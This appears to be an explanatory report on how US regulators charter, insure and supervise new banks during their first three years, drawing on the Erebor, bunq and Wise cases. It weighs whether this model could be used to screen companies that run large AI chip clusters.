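# New-bank charter review and probation as a model for screening compute operators

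## How are new banks let in, and why compare them with compute operators?

New-bank chartering is how a government decides who may open a bank. In the United States, founders must show regulators their business plan, capital and managers before the bank can start taking deposits. For about three years after opening, the bank is in effect on probation, with extra conditions and closer supervision. Regulators call a bank in this period a de novo bank, and they usually treat it as new until those years are over and it looks stable.

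The same approach might suit companies that build and run large clusters of AI chips. No government appears to run a charter system for these companies, so any comparison has to start from how the bank system works and what it is for.

### Two agencies, two decisions

A bank charter is the legal permission to operate as a bank. The states grant charters, and so does the federal government, through the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which also supervises the national banks it charters. The OCC's guide for applicants, the *Comptroller's Licensing Manual* (2021), covers full-service banks as well as trust banks, credit card banks and others that limit their activities. Whatever type of bank it plans to open, a company may not do any banking business until the OCC has issued the charter.

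Deposit insurance is a separate matter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) promises depositors that they will get their money back, up to a limit, if their bank fails. The agency was created in 1933 in response to the thousands of bank failures of the 1920s and early 1930s. According to the FDIC's *What We Do*, the standard limit is $250,000 per depositor, per bank, for each category of account ownership, and no depositor has lost insured money since the insurance began on January 1, 1934. In the second quarter of 2026, the FDIC (2026) counted 4,238 insured banks and savings institutions.

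The OCC decides whether a company may be a national bank, and the FDIC decides whether to insure its deposits. The OCC gives final approval only once the organisers have every other approval they need, including the FDIC's if the bank will take ordinary deposits from the public. For a state-chartered bank, the state regulator decides on the charter instead of the OCC, and the FDIC still decides on insurance.

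The two decisions overlap a good deal. Organisers fill in one application form for both agencies, and both look at capital, managers and likely earnings. The OCC also considers the risk to the FDIC's insurance fund, and the head of the OCC sits on the FDIC's board. But the FDIC's handbook for organisers, *Applying for Deposit Insurance* (2025), says that applicants must meet each agency's requirements separately. This duplication is sensible because the FDIC's fund pays if the OCC lets in a bank that later fails.

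Erebor Bank, of Columbus, Ohio, is a recent example of the sequence. The technology billionaire Palmer Luckey founded it, and its intended customers include AI and defence companies. On October 15, 2025, the OCC gave it preliminary conditional approval, which allowed it to organise but not to open. In the approval letter, *Application to Charter Erebor Bank, National Association, Columbus, Ohio (Proposed)* (2025), the OCC assumed the bank would obtain FDIC insurance and reserved the right to change or withdraw the approval in the meantime. The FDIC approved the insurance in December, after its staff weighed seven factors required by law. The final charter followed less than two months later, and Erebor opened with $635 million in capital, according to the trade news site Banking Dive. It was the first full-service national bank to open in five years, according to a count the OCC (2026) published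 in August.

The FDIC has since changed its side of the process. Under its *Revised Procedures for Processing Federal Deposit Insurance Applications* (2026), an applicant that meets the requirements gets a contingent authorisation within 120 days and an approval within the following 12 months. Most applicants will be able to file with both agencies at the same time.

### Why screen banks at all?

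Most businesses open without any official reading their business plan. If a restaurant fails, the losses fall mainly on its owners, lenders and landlord, all of whom chose to deal with it. A bank is different because most of the money it lends belongs to other people.

A standard measure of how much belongs to the owners is the tier 1 leverage ratio. The OCC (2026) defines it as tier 1 capital divided by average total consolidated assets. Tier 1 capital is the bank's core capital, mostly what shareholders have paid in and the profits the bank has kept. A bank with 8 dollars of capital for 100 dollars of assets has a ratio of 8 percent:

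$$\frac{8}{100} = 8\%$$

The bank owes the other 92 dollars to depositors and other creditors. If it loses 5 dollars on bad loans, the owners absorb the loss and 3 dollars of capital remain. If it loses 10, the owners' 8 dollars are gone and the bank is 2 dollars short of what it owes. A bank that started with 12 dollars of capital would have 2 dollars left after the same 10-dollar loss.

Growth also lowers the ratio. If the bank with 8 dollars of capital expands to 160 dollars of assets without raising new capital, its ratio drops to 5 percent. A minimum ratio therefore also limits how quickly a bank can grow, because its capital has to keep pace with its assets.

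Regulators set a higher minimum capital requirement for some banks than for others. Small banks can opt into simplified capital rules, and regulators lowered the threshold for those rules from 9 percent to 8 percent in 2026, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Finalize Changes to Community Bank Leverage Ratio*. Erebor must hold at least 12 percent for its first three years under the approvals from both of its regulators.

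When a bank cannot cover what it owes, the insurance fund is usually the first to pay. Banks, not Congress, finance the fund through premiums the FDIC charges them, so careful banks pay for reckless ones. The federal government backs the FDIC with its full faith and credit, as Brookings' *How does deposit insurance work* explains, which makes taxpayers the last to pay. Depositors with more than the insured limit of $250,000 can also lose money. About 39 percent of all US bank deposits were uninsured at the end of March 2025, according to FDIC figures that Brookings cites. Businesses and other large organisations often hold more than the limit in an account. A company that keeps its payroll money at a bank did, in a sense, choose that bank, but it could hardly have inspected the loan book first.

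Deposit insurance makes screening more necessary. A depositor with $50,000 in an insured account has no reason to ask whether the bank is sound, so a bank that opened last month can attract deposits almost as easily as a century-old one, perhaps by paying a little more interest. Insurance is valuable largely because it calms depositors who might otherwise rush to withdraw at the first rumour. But it also removes the caution that would normally hold back an unproven bank, so official screening has to replace some of it. Since 1935, Congress has required the FDIC to consider specific factors before insuring a bank, and these now include the risk to the insurance fund.

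The OCC looks for banks with a reasonable chance of success, a standard that allows for some failures, and it warns that its approval is no assurance against risk for organisers or investors. It can accept some failures because the United States has a well-practised way of closing banks. The agency that granted the charter normally shuts the bank down, and the FDIC takes over. Most often, the FDIC sells the deposits and loans to another bank, and the depositors automatically become that bank's customers. Screening new banks is therefore one safeguard among several, and anyone who wants to copy it for another industry should check whether that industry has the others.

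### Compute operators, neoclouds and hyperscalers

"Compute" is the AI industry's word for processing power. A compute operator is a company that runs large clusters of AI chips, for itself or for customers. The chips in a cluster are wired together so that they can work on one job. Meta, for example, builds clusters to train and run its own AI models. Compute operators also include two kinds of cloud company. Hyperscalers are the few very large, long-established ones, such as Amazon. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are young companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Hyperscalers rent out AI chips too, but they have many other lines of business to fall back on, and years of dealings with regulators and demanding customers.

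The newsletter Interconnected compared clouds with banks in 2023, shortly before a White House order on AI that was expected to make cloud companies share customer information with the government. It argued that "know your customer" rules, which require banks to find out who they are dealing with, would carry over to clouds quite well. Enforcement would be practical, it argued, because only a handful of cloud companies mattered, compared with more than 4,000 American banks. The hyperscalers were also used to strict compliance, partly because banks were among their customers.

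Those are reasonable arguments for customer checks, but they give little support to a charter, because both depend on the hyperscalers being few, old and experienced. A charter with a probation period is designed for a firm that nobody knows much about yet. The newsletter mentioned two young companies, CoreWeave and Lambda Labs, only in passing, as upstarts. It also conceded that new duties on cloud companies could make the biggest ones stronger. That worry is more serious for a charter, because customer checks burden every company in the market, whereas a charter review can keep a new one out entirely.

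### The case for the comparison, and the obvious doubt

New banks and new compute operators can both grow fast and impose losses on other people before they have a track record. A new bank can fund its growth with insured deposits, and its loans take time to go bad, so it may look healthiest when it is taking on the most risk. A compute operator can buy chips with money from investors and lenders, and may be running a large cluster before any outsider knows how well it guards the machines or how carefully it picks its customers. If someone steals an AI model from the cluster or uses the cluster for an attack, many of the victims will never have dealt with the operator.

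Penalties after the fact are a weak remedy for both new banks and new compute operators. A young firm may have little money left by the time the damage is clear, and evidence of its carelessness builds up only while it is already able to do harm. Screening followed by probation is a reasonable response. The regulator examines what it can see in advance, mainly the plan, the money and the people, and then watches the firm closely until there is a record to judge. This approach is also fairly mild because it lets the newcomer open.

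The comparison is open to doubt because a bank's danger is mostly financial, while a compute cluster's mostly is not. Capital protects depositors because both the capital and the losses it absorbs are in dollars, so a regulator can estimate how bad a year a bank with a 12 percent capital ratio could survive. A regulator can't make the same estimate for a stolen model. An operator could have ample capital and poor security. Its money might compensate some of the victims or pay for an orderly shutdown, but it could not undo the theft.

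Deposit insurance has no obvious counterpart for compute operators either. The FDIC can set terms for a new bank because the bank wants deposit insurance, without which few ordinary depositors would trust an unknown name. A company that rents out chips does not depend on any comparable guarantee, so a government that wanted to screen such companies would need another source of leverage, most likely a law requiring them to have a licence.

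Still, a large part of the bank review concerns the people involved rather than capital. The OCC considers whether the managers are competent in the particular business they propose and whether the organisers know the relevant law. The FDIC calls the quality of management the single most important contributor to any institution's success. It would be fair to ask the same things about someone who wants to run a cluster. But bank examiners can compare an applicant with thousands of existing banks and about ninety years of insured failures, while an examiner of compute operators would start with almost nothing to compare against.

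### Three open questions

Whether the bank system is a good model depends first on whether it works for banks. Screening and probation might have kept weak banks from opening and steadied those that did, or new banks might have kept failing at much the same rate. Strict screening also keeps some sound banks from opening, which is hard to see. If the results are poor in banking, where losses are in dollars and regulators have decades of practice, there is little reason to expect better results with AI chips.

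The business plan and the check on managers in new-bank review have fairly natural equivalents for a compute company, but the leverage ratio does not, or at least its equivalent would have to measure something other than money. Screening compute operators with the same paperwork but without the safeguards would be worse than not screening them if it led people to trust the operators it approved.

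Bank timetables may also be too slow for compute operators. A national bank has up to 18 months to open after preliminary approval, then spends about three years under special conditions. Those periods suit a business in which trouble tends to build up slowly. A compute operator that multiplied its number of chips within a year could become a very different company from the one the regulator approved, and it might finish its most dangerous period of growth before a supervisor on a bank's timetable completed the first review.

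## What must a new bank prove before it may open?

The OCC first judges a proposed national bank's plan and the people behind it, and aims to decide within 120 days of receiving a complete application. The founders then have 18 months to open, and the OCC makes its final decision after examiners have visited the bank and checked that it is ready. A bank that used all this time would open about 22 months after its founders applied. The OCC splits the process so that founders know their proposal has passed a first test before they spend heavily on raising capital and hiring staff, though they bear the costs themselves if they are refused.

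### The prefiling meeting

At least five people must organise a national bank, and they normally become its first directors. The OCC expects all of them to meet its licensing staff before they apply, and it rarely waives the meeting. They send a short briefing in advance covering the planned activities, the organisers' biographies, the proposed chief executive, any business between the bank and its insiders, and how much capital they intend to raise. FDIC staff may also attend the meeting if the bank will take insured deposits.

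Founders who stop after the meeting lose little. The FDIC will also review a draft of the whole proposal before they file, and it expects to give overall feedback within 60 days, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The OCC offers no equivalent review.

### The application

The founders file the form that both agencies share, together with a business plan and a report on the career and finances of each known insider (organisers, directors, executive officers and principal shareholders). The insiders also give fingerprints, and the organisers certify that the application contains no material misrepresentation or omission. The OCC won't accept an application that does not identify the chief executive, but the founders can ask it to keep the name confidential until it decides, which helps if the person still works for another bank.

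The founders publish a notice in a local newspaper, and the public generally has 30 days to comment.

Established banking groups can get a quicker review. If a group whose main bank is in good standing applies to open another full-service bank offering similar services, the application counts as approved 45 days after the OCC receives it or 15 days after the comment period closes, whichever is later, unless the OCC steps in first. Independent founders, about whom the OCC knows less, get more scrutiny and must wait for explicit approval.

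### The business plan

The business plan must cover at least three years, or longer if the bank will need longer to become steadily profitable. It has to forecast demand, competition and economic conditions realistically, describe the risks in the bank's products and explain how managers will control them. The OCC also wants founders to work through best and worst cases and set out an alternative strategy in case growth, interest rates, costs or the mix of loans and deposits differ greatly from the forecast. That strategy has to include a realistic way to raise more capital.

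A refusal from August 2026 shows how the OCC assesses such a plan. The Dutch online bank bunq wanted to open a US bank that would offer deposit accounts and unsecured credit cards. The OCC objected in its refusal letter, *Corporate Decision #1384* (2026), that bunq had based its forecast of late card payments on projections for Europe. bunq had also planned to set aside less for bad loans than other credit card banks under OCC supervision, and it later raised the figure without giving any analysis to support the change. It also had not budgeted for the spending that a company with no name recognition in the United States would probably need to compete there.

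The OCC could call bunq's loan reserves too low because it had figures from other card banks. Without comparable figures, a regulator of compute operators could check whether a plan was internally consistent but would struggle to show that a particular number was wrong.

### Managers and directors

The OCC grants a charter only if it considers the proposed managers and directors competent, and it looks for experience relevant to what the bank will sell. The chief executive should have helped to develop the business plan, and should have managed a bank, or been an officer of a similar institution, in a relevant line of business. If the OCC finds the chief executive unqualified, it normally rejects the whole application. Its objection to an executive applies only to that job at that bank, so the same person may be acceptable in another post. Organisers who know little about banking can still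 obtain a charter if their senior executives have the experience they lack.

None of the managers, organisers or directors proposed for bunq's US bank had OCC-recognised experience in unsecured credit cards, which were to be the bank's main form of lending. The proposed chief executive intended to work part-time and spend most of the year outside the United States. He already ran bunq's Dutch bank, but the OCC pointed out that US banking law did not apply there.

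The OCC also expects directors to buy enough stock to show commitment in proportion to their means. Insiders may not pay less for their shares than other investors do. The OCC discourages bonuses based only on growth, which is sensible because a new bank can easily grow by lending carelessly.

### Capital and the market test

The capital a national bank must start with depends on its plan. The founders propose an amount and defend it, and the OCC can demand more. A community bank with ordinary products, a small territory and an experienced team generally needs no extra capital, but a bank with an unproven strategy, unusual products or a very competitive market generally needs more. Whatever the plan, the OCC expects a tier 1 leverage ratio of at least 8 percent in the early years.

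The founders also have to show where the money will come from. bunq's application listed the owner's personal holdings as the source of its $50 million in starting capital, but later information pointed to a dividend from the Dutch bank. Revised projections then raised the total to $58.3 million, with no explanation of the source of the extra money. The OCC asked about this several times, in writing and in interviews, and never got a clear answer.

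Most founders don't have all their capital when they apply. After the first approval they have 12 months to raise it, and the OCC treats this as a market test. If investors won't put up the money in that time, there is probably too little demand for the bank. The OCC considers the test less reliable when brokers or other third parties raise the money, especially if much of it comes from outside the area the bank will serve. Passing the test shows that investors expect a profit, but it is weak evidence about the bank's risks to other people.

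The OCC judges the plan and the people together, and strength in one area can offset weakness in another. But some weaknesses also make other areas weaker. An unrealistic earnings forecast, for example, makes the proposed capital look less adequate, because losses would reduce it.

### Background checks and the field investigation

While it reviews the paperwork, the OCC checks each insider's competence, experience, integrity and finances, and verifies for itself what the founders submitted. The FDIC may rely on the OCC's checks instead of repeating them.

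The OCC then generally sends examiners to meet the founders. It conducts this field investigation for every proposal from an independent group and for most from holding companies. The examiners interview the founders, officers and principal shareholders and review relevant records. They assess whether the group can carry out its plan, whether the executives understand the business and whether the projections are realistic for that market. They also look for major changes to the plan that the founders have not reported, and they may talk to competing banks, local officials and community groups. At the end they meet the founders again and describe their findings in general terms.

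Interviews are useful because a business plan written by a hired consultant can look good even if the founders would find it harder to defend its assumptions under questioning. If the OCC has to keep asking for clarification, it may also count that against the founders as a sign that they don't know how a bank works.

### The two agencies' decisions

The OCC can refuse an application if it has significant supervisory or compliance concerns, if approval would conflict with law, regulation or its own policy, or if the founders withhold information it needs. ICBA, a trade group for community banks, reports in *OCC prioritizes de novo banks* (2026) that the agency said in August 2026 it had decided many recent applications within 120 days of receiving a complete file.

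If the OCC decides in the founders' favor, it grants them preliminary conditional approval. The approval letter lists what they must finish before opening and conditions that can continue afterwards. The OCC can still change, suspend or withdraw the approval if the facts it relied on change materially.

Before it insures the deposits, the FDIC must weigh seven factors set by law:

- the state of the bank's finances, past and present
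- whether it has enough capital, in a suitable form
- how much it is likely to earn
- its managers' character and fitness for the job
- the danger it poses to the insurance fund
- how well it would meet the needs of the local community
- whether its legal powers fit the aims of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act

A proposed bank has no track record, so the FDIC's *Deposit Insurance Applications Procedures Manual* (2019) directed staff to look mainly at its managers, capital and business plan when judging whether it would succeed. The OCC concentrates on much the same things. The FDIC generally approves the insurance if its findings on the seven factors are favourable. Otherwise, it may let the applicant withdraw before it issues a refusal.

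The OCC can also consider the seven factors, and in bunq's case it found against the bank on four of them: capital, earnings, management and the risk to the insurance fund. It faulted management's character and fitness because bunq's managers had given it inconsistent information. A founder can therefore do badly on character without a criminal record or a past bankruptcy.

### From preliminary approval to opening day

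The founders now have to finish hiring, prepare the premises, write policies and test the computer systems. They also need insurance against losses from employee dishonesty, and the OCC won't give final approval until they have chosen an insurer. An unrelated insured bank holds the investors' money in the meantime. If the founders fail to raise the required capital within 12 months, the preliminary approval lapses and investors get their money back. It also lapses if the bank has not opened within 18 months. The OCC normally refuses extensions, except for delays outside the founders' control, such as bad weather or a late building permit.

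The founders must tell the OCC promptly about any significant change, such as the loss of the chief executive, a new product, faster planned growth or a change of owners. Otherwise, they could win approval for a cautious plan and then open a much riskier bank. The OCC may let them proceed, add conditions or revoke the approval. If the change is big enough, it may treat the original application as abandoned and ask for a new one.

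The preopening examination is the last major step. The founders request it at least 60 days before the planned opening, and examiners visit at least 14 days before the opening. They check whether the directors and managers are ready to start, whether the bank can identify, measure, monitor and control its risks, and how it will oversee outside suppliers. If they find serious faults, such as computer systems that are not ready, the OCC can delay the opening until the directors fix them. Once the OCC is satisfied, it issues the charter and the bank may start business.

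Before the preopening examination, regulators have mostly been judging a proposal. The examination lets them look at the bank itself, though it has no customers yet. Examiners can see that controls exist and that staff understand them, but they can't tell whether those controls will work when loan officers are trying to meet targets. That is a good reason to keep special conditions in place after the bank opens.

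### What changed in 2026

Under the OCC's *Filing Decision Process* (Bulletin 2026-27, June 17, 2026), the agency returns a materially deficient application without a decision, before doing any meaningful work on it. It may also return an application if the founders' answers to follow-up questions are inadequate. Founders must define every product "with particularity", explain how it will work in practice and describe the management structure that will control its risks.

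The OCC also plans to publish all its denials, with reasons. A refused applicant may apply again. The agency presented the bulletin as a reminder of its existing practice, and returning weak applications fits its older guidance. Returning them also makes the 120-day target easier to meet, because the target applies only to complete applications.

The FDIC announced its new two-phase process on August 10, and it applies to applications received after August 15. In 2019 the FDIC aimed to act within four months of receiving a "substantially complete" application, so an applicant could spend a long time answering questions before the four months began. The period is now 120 days, counted from the day the application arrives. By day 30, staff check that the application is complete and start background checks. They hold the first interviews with management by day 90 and issue a contingent authorisation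 by day 120 if the applicant qualifies. The FDIC wants founders to learn its view of their application before they spend much on capital raising, staff and infrastructure. The OCC gives preliminary approval for the same reason.

The second phase covers details that founders can rarely settle at the start, such as final contracts, pay packages, leases and the list of shareholders. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reproduced the FDIC's schedule, which compares with the OCC's as follows.

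| Step | OCC charter | FDIC insurance |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | Target of 120 days from a complete application | 120 days from receipt, for applicants that qualify |
| Next deadline | Capital raised within 12 months of preliminary approval | Insurance approval within 12 months of contingent authorisation |
| Preopening examination | At least 14 days before opening | 30 days before opening |
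| Opening | Within 18 months of preliminary approval | Within 6 months of insurance approval |

The two schedules fit together fairly well on paper. But Davis Polk notes that the agencies don't have to decide at the same time, so founders could have the OCC's approval and still be waiting for the FDIC's. The FDIC also hasn't said what happens to an applicant that falls short at day 120. It might return the application, refuse it or leave it pending.

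Whether banks will open any sooner is uncertain. Under the old process, the FDIC took about five months from receiving the application to approve Erebor and seven and a half months to approve another new bank, Augustus, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm still considers 18 months a reasonable minimum estimate for many applicants until there is evidence of something quicker. Chorazak, Freas and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Charter Update*, a memo from the law firm Skadden, expect the faster schedule to move work to the period before filing, so founders would spend longer preparing their applications.

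### How Wise was turned down

The London-based payments company Wise applied in June 2025 to open Wise National Trust in Austin, Texas. It would have been a national trust bank, a type of national bank that can operate without deposit insurance. Wise planned to offer multi-currency accounts with debit cards, process payments for customers and other financial institutions, and provide fiduciary services (looking after assets on someone else's behalf). Wise was then reaching the US payment system through other banks, and a charter might have led to its own account at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

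On July 9, 2025, less than a month after the application, a group of state regulators made public a consent order against Wise's American subsidiary, Wise US, over its controls against money laundering. Wise US agreed to pay $4.2 million. The OCC's refusal letter, *Corporate Decision #1381* (2026), describes the failings. Wise US had problems investigating and reporting suspicious activity, and it had filed some reports late. There were doubts about the data it used to monitor transactions. It had not arranged independent reviews often enough, and it had been slow to fix faults that examiners and its own auditors had found.

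The OCC refused the application on July 21, 2026, for several reasons. It could not conclude that the trust bank would obey the law, because the bank would rely heavily on the same Wise controls that had failed. The application did not adequately address the main deficiencies. The trust bank would also have faced additional anti-money-laundering rules, and Wise US had not followed the rules that already applied to it.

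The OCC's other reasons concerned people. It tied the organisers to the long-running failures at Wise US and faulted them for choosing directors and managers with too little experience of money-laundering controls. Wise US had also never done fiduciary work, and the OCC found that the proposed managers and directors did not know enough about the rules national banks must follow when they do it. None of the stated reasons concerned capital or profits, so an applicant can evidently fail on its people and controls alone. Those parts of the review would transfer most easily to compute operators.

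The OCC named the field investigation as one source for the decision but did not report what the examiners found. Lawyers at the firm Katten took the reference as a sign that the agency looks beyond written submissions, Seay (2026) reported for S&P Global. That seems right, since the OCC also drew on information from other regulators. But an outsider can't tell whether the interviews exposed something new or only confirmed what was in the consent order.

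The decision took about 13 months, more than three times the 120-day target. The OCC did not say when it considered the application complete, so part of that time may not count toward the target. Prescott Ford, a consultant and former OCC examiner, told Seay that a refusal based on the consent order alone would not have taken over a year. Similarly, the OCC wrote in the letter that such orders are important but not decisive.

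On the day the news came out, Wise's US-listed shares fell about 6 percent, and its London shares fell as much as 11 percent. Wise said it would resubmit a "viable" application. But Katten (2026) cited reports that the company had dropped the trust charter and planned to apply under a new federal law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar.

The OCC had a good deal of evidence in this case because Wise US already held money-transmitter licences in 48 states. Other regulators had examined the firm, and its failures were on record. A reviewer assessing a young compute operator that no agency had examined would have to rely much more on interviews and the operator's plan.

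### Reasons for no, few reasons for yes

Public refusals like this one are unusual. According to Seay, regulators have almost always told weak applicants privately that they would fail, which gave them a chance to withdraw. This spared companies embarrassment, but later applicants learned little from earlier mistakes as a result. Anyone planning a bank can now read in the Wise and bunq letters that a part-time chief executive or an unexplained source of capital may contribute to a refusal.

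Approvals are less informative. The OCC publishes them, and its *Interpretations and Actions* for February 2026 lists its decisions on charter applications from Nubank and UKG. But SEON, which sells fraud-prevention software, fairly complains in *The OCC Only Explains Itself When It Says No* that the OCC explains at length why the law allows it to approve a bank but says almost nothing about why it judged that bank fit to open.

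A public list of a new bank's weak points would not help it win depositors' trust, which may be a decent reason not to publish one. But without such a list, outsiders can't see how close an approved bank came to being rejected, or whether the OCC treated two similar applicants alike. Bankers can learn some of this by hiring lawyers and former examiners who have seen many applications. The first companies to apply for a compute charter would have nobody with that experience to ask.

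## What rules bind a new bank in its first three years?

The OCC explains little about why it approves a bank, but it does publish the terms. According to its licensing manual, the OCC attaches three standing conditions to the approval of every new bank, normally for the first three years:

- The bank must keep its tier 1 leverage ratio at 8 percent or higher.
- It needs the OCC's written non-objection before any significant deviation from its approved business plan.
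- It needs the same before it hires an executive officer or changes its board of directors.

A non-objection is a letter in which the OCC declines to stop a step the bank has proposed. The OCC imposes the conditions because new banks are more likely than established ones to fail or get into serious trouble in a downturn, and may take several years to become stable.

### How regulators enforce the conditions

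Each of these terms is a "condition imposed in writing", a phrase from 12 USC 1818, the main federal law on enforcement against banks. Normally, a regulator that objects to a change at a bank has to show that the bank is breaking the law or operating unsafely, and the bank can dispute that. Once a condition is in place, the regulator only has to show that the bank broke it.

If examiners find a significant deviation that the bank never cleared with them, the OCC will at least cite a violation. It can also fine the bank or take other enforcement action, depending on how serious it considers the deviation. The law also lets regulators order a bank to stop and, in serious cases, lets them remove the people responsible.

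A bank that makes a harmless change might therefore receive no more than a citation. That seems reasonable, but it may also encourage an impatient bank to make changes before explaining them.

### How the leverage ratio limits size

Because a bank's capital has to keep pace with its assets, the minimum ratio sets an upper limit on its size:

$$\text{largest permitted assets} = \frac{\text{tier 1 capital}}{\text{minimum ratio}}$$

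Erebor Bank's approvals show how this works. The FDIC's *Application for Federal Deposit Insurance*, the order that approved the bank's insurance on December 16, 2025, required at least $276 million in initial capital. At the 12 percent ratio that both regulators set for its first three years, that would have allowed the bank to hold $2.3 billion of assets:

$$\frac{\$276\text{ million}}{0.12} = \$2.3\text{ billion}$$

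At the usual 8 percent, the same capital would have supported $3.45 billion, so the stricter ratio cut the bank's maximum size by a third.

Losses lower the limit further. If the bank lost $36 million, it would have $240 million of capital left and could hold only $2.0 billion of assets. Each dollar lost lowers the limit by more than eight dollars. A bank that had been right at its limit would still have $2.264 billion of assets after the loss, so it would have to shed $264 million of assets or raise $36 million from investors. It could not try to recover by growing, as young companies are often tempted to do.

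The OCC sets the ratio separately for each bank. *Application to Charter Nubank, National Association, McLean, Virginia (Proposed)* (2026), the OCC's approval letter for a US bank planned by the digital banking company Nubank, required a ratio of 11 percent and at least $504 million in initial capital.

| Case | Capital | Minimum ratio | Largest permitted assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erebor, FDIC's minimum capital | $276 million | 12% | $2.3 billion |
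| Same capital at the usual ratio | $276 million | 8% | $3.45 billion |
| Erebor's minimum after a $36 million loss | $240 million | 12% | $2.0 billion |
| Erebor, capital at opening | $635 million | 12% | $5.3 billion |
| Nubank, OCC's minimum capital | $504 million | 11% | $4.6 billion |

The leverage ratio is crude because it treats all assets alike. A billion dollars in Treasury bills requires as much capital as a billion dollars in risky loans. A bank could replace the bills with the loans and become far more dangerous without breaching its ratio. The condition on the business plan is partly meant to prevent this.

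### What counts as a significant deviation

The OCC defines a significant deviation as a material departure from the bank's plan or operations after it opens. Any new product, service, activity or market that was not in the approved plan also counts. The manual gives these examples:

- growth, such as planning a large expansion of one product
- strategy, such as turning from small-business lending to large commercial property projects
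- lines of business, such as starting to offer credit cards or subprime loans
- funding, such as replacing core deposits with brokered deposits, which third parties place at the bank for their clients
- scope, such as entering new and untested markets
- stock plans that the OCC did not review before the charter
- relationships with a parent or affiliate, such as coming to depend on one for funding or back-office work

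The list is not exhaustive. It leaves out changes in management and control, because other rules cover them.

When a bank gives notice of a deviation, supervisors assess whether it would significantly raise the bank's risk. They consider the possible effect on earnings and capital, and whether the bank can measure and control the new risk. The OCC accepts that some deviations are prudent, for instance when the local market changes. It can send a non-objection letter, object and give its reasons, or allow the change on further conditions, which are also enforceable and which it must publish.

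Weak financial results are not in themselves a deviation, but the rule is less clear about rapid growth. A bank that grows quickly because of a product it never disclosed needed a non-objection first. If a bank follows its approved strategy but attracts far more business than it forecast, the growth "may or may not" count as a deviation, depending on its type.

This makes some sense, since a bank can't always predict a surge in customers. Examiners can still respond to unplanned growth by telling the board to fix risk controls that the bank has outgrown. But they would be acting after the growth, whereas the deviation rule is meant to let them review a change beforehand. That leaves the leverage ratio as the only firm limit. The same gap would matter a great deal in a charter for compute operators, because a company could increase its number of chips tenfold while doing exactly what it had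 told the regulator it would do.

The OCC narrowed the gap somewhat for Erebor. The bank must give 60 days' notice of a deviation from its business plan, including a change to the plan's risk and operating limits. Some of these limits are meant to keep its assets highly liquid (easy to turn into cash). If the plan also limits growth, the bank needs permission to raise those limits, but the OCC's letter does not show whether the plan contains any.

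### New directors and executives

OCC regulations let the agency block the appointment of any officer or director for at least two years after a new bank opens. The standard conditions generally extend this period to three years. Without this power, the owners could replace the bank's managers a week after opening, and the months the OCC spent assessing them would be wasted.

For Erebor, the OCC specified that the rule covers the officer responsible for anti-money-laundering compliance and the chief information security officer. Nubank's letter adds the chief technology officer and the executive overseeing its custody of digital assets, among others. The OCC evidently tailors the list to how it thinks each bank could go wrong. The head of security would be an obvious choice for the list in a charter for compute operators.

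The OCC has no deadline for deciding on these appointments, so a bank that loses a key executive could wait a while for permission to appoint a successor.

### Closer supervision

All new banks receive what the OCC calls enhanced supervision. At least once a quarter, the OCC compares the bank's performance with its projections and checks that it is meeting its conditions. Examiners visit the bank on site within 6 months of its opening and examine it fully within 12. They then repeat the full examination every 12 months, with visits in between, until the bank loses its de novo status.

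At the interim visits, examiners check whether the bank is meeting the conditions, how it is progressing against its plan, how it handles risk and whether it has corrected earlier faults. The visits can become shorter and more targeted as the bank stabilizes.

Many established banks are examined much less often than new banks. Small banks in good condition can go 18 months between full examinations. In September 2026, regulators raised the size limit for this schedule from $3 billion to $6 billion of assets (Federal Reserve, *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks*, 2026).

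The business plan is therefore useful to supervisors well after the charter decision. A new bank has no past results, but examiners can compare its performance with its own forecast. A bank whose deposits are 40 percent below or above the forecast has to explain the difference.

### Leaving de novo status

A bank doesn't graduate automatically on its third birthday. The OCC keeps a bank in de novo status for as long as it considers necessary, generally at least three years, and releases it only when it is stable in four respects:

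- **Earnings.** The bank has been profitable, in line with its plan, for at least four consecutive quarters, and reasonable projections indicate that the profits will last.
- **Operations.** Audits and examinations have shown that its internal controls and risk management work and can support the growth it expects.
- **Management.** The senior managers and directors have been in place long enough to show that they are effective, and examiners believe they can carry out the plan.
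- **Plans.** The bank has followed its latest approved business plan long enough to show that the plan works, and it has realistic sources of extra capital.

Release therefore depends on a bank's performance as well as its age. Suppose a bank first makes a profit in its tenth quarter. Even if it stays profitable, it can't meet the earnings test until the end of its thirteenth quarter, three months after its third year ends. An unprofitable quarter in between would restart the count. A bank that replaced its chief executive in its third year might also have to wait, because the new one would have had little time to establish a record.

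A new bank that does well early generally still has to complete the full three years of probation. This is a sensible precaution because loans take a long time to go bad.

Under the manual, the OCC may also keep some conditions in force after de novo status ends, such as the higher capital minimum or the rule on deviations. Erebor's letter, however, limits all three conditions to the first three years of operation. To keep the 12 percent ratio any longer, the OCC would presumably have to impose it again by a separate decision.

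### Erebor's first ten months

Erebor's official start date is February 6, 2026, according to BankRegReports' *Bank Comparison*, which draws on banks' regulatory filings. An early filing showed 55 employees and no loans.

In an unusual arrangement, the bank's initial paid-in capital was only $100, according to the OCC's letter, for shares issued to the founders in return for their services. The rest was to come from a binding commitment to supply equity. The FDIC required at least $276 million in capital, so the bank could not open without that equity.

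The FDIC also required the bank to use a capital call agreement, a contract under which the bank can demand more capital. The bank must issue the demand within three business days if its leverage ratio falls below the OCC's minimum, or if it no longer qualifies for the simplified capital rules for community banks and is not well capitalised under the ordinary rules. The maximum amount is redacted in the published order. The bank can't weaken the agreement without the OCC's non-objection. This kind of agreement is better than a plan to look for investors later, because investors are hardest to find when a bank is in trouble.

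The FDIC also required Erebor to prepare for possible failure. Before its deposit insurance took effect, the bank's systems had to be able to stop all deposit transactions immediately at a time the FDIC chose, so that the agency could determine exactly what each depositor was owed.

Erebor has grown quickly since then. Its deposits rose from $1.1 billion at the end of March to more than $4 billion by early July, and it gained almost 400 customers, according to the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒's *Erebor Bank 搶搭加密與 AI 熱潮 估值飆破 80 億美元* (2026). Dina (2026), in *Palmer Luckey's Erebor bank eyes $8bn valuation*, also reported that deposits had nearly quadrupled to $4 billion. *Erebor Bank, N.A*, a page on Visbanking, which compiles banks' filings, shows $7.11 billion in deposits and $8.67 billion in total assets for the third quarter. By late November the bank had made more than $1 billion in loans,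 according to Stenlund's *Entreprenörens nischbank går som tåget* (2026), published on a Swedish business site.

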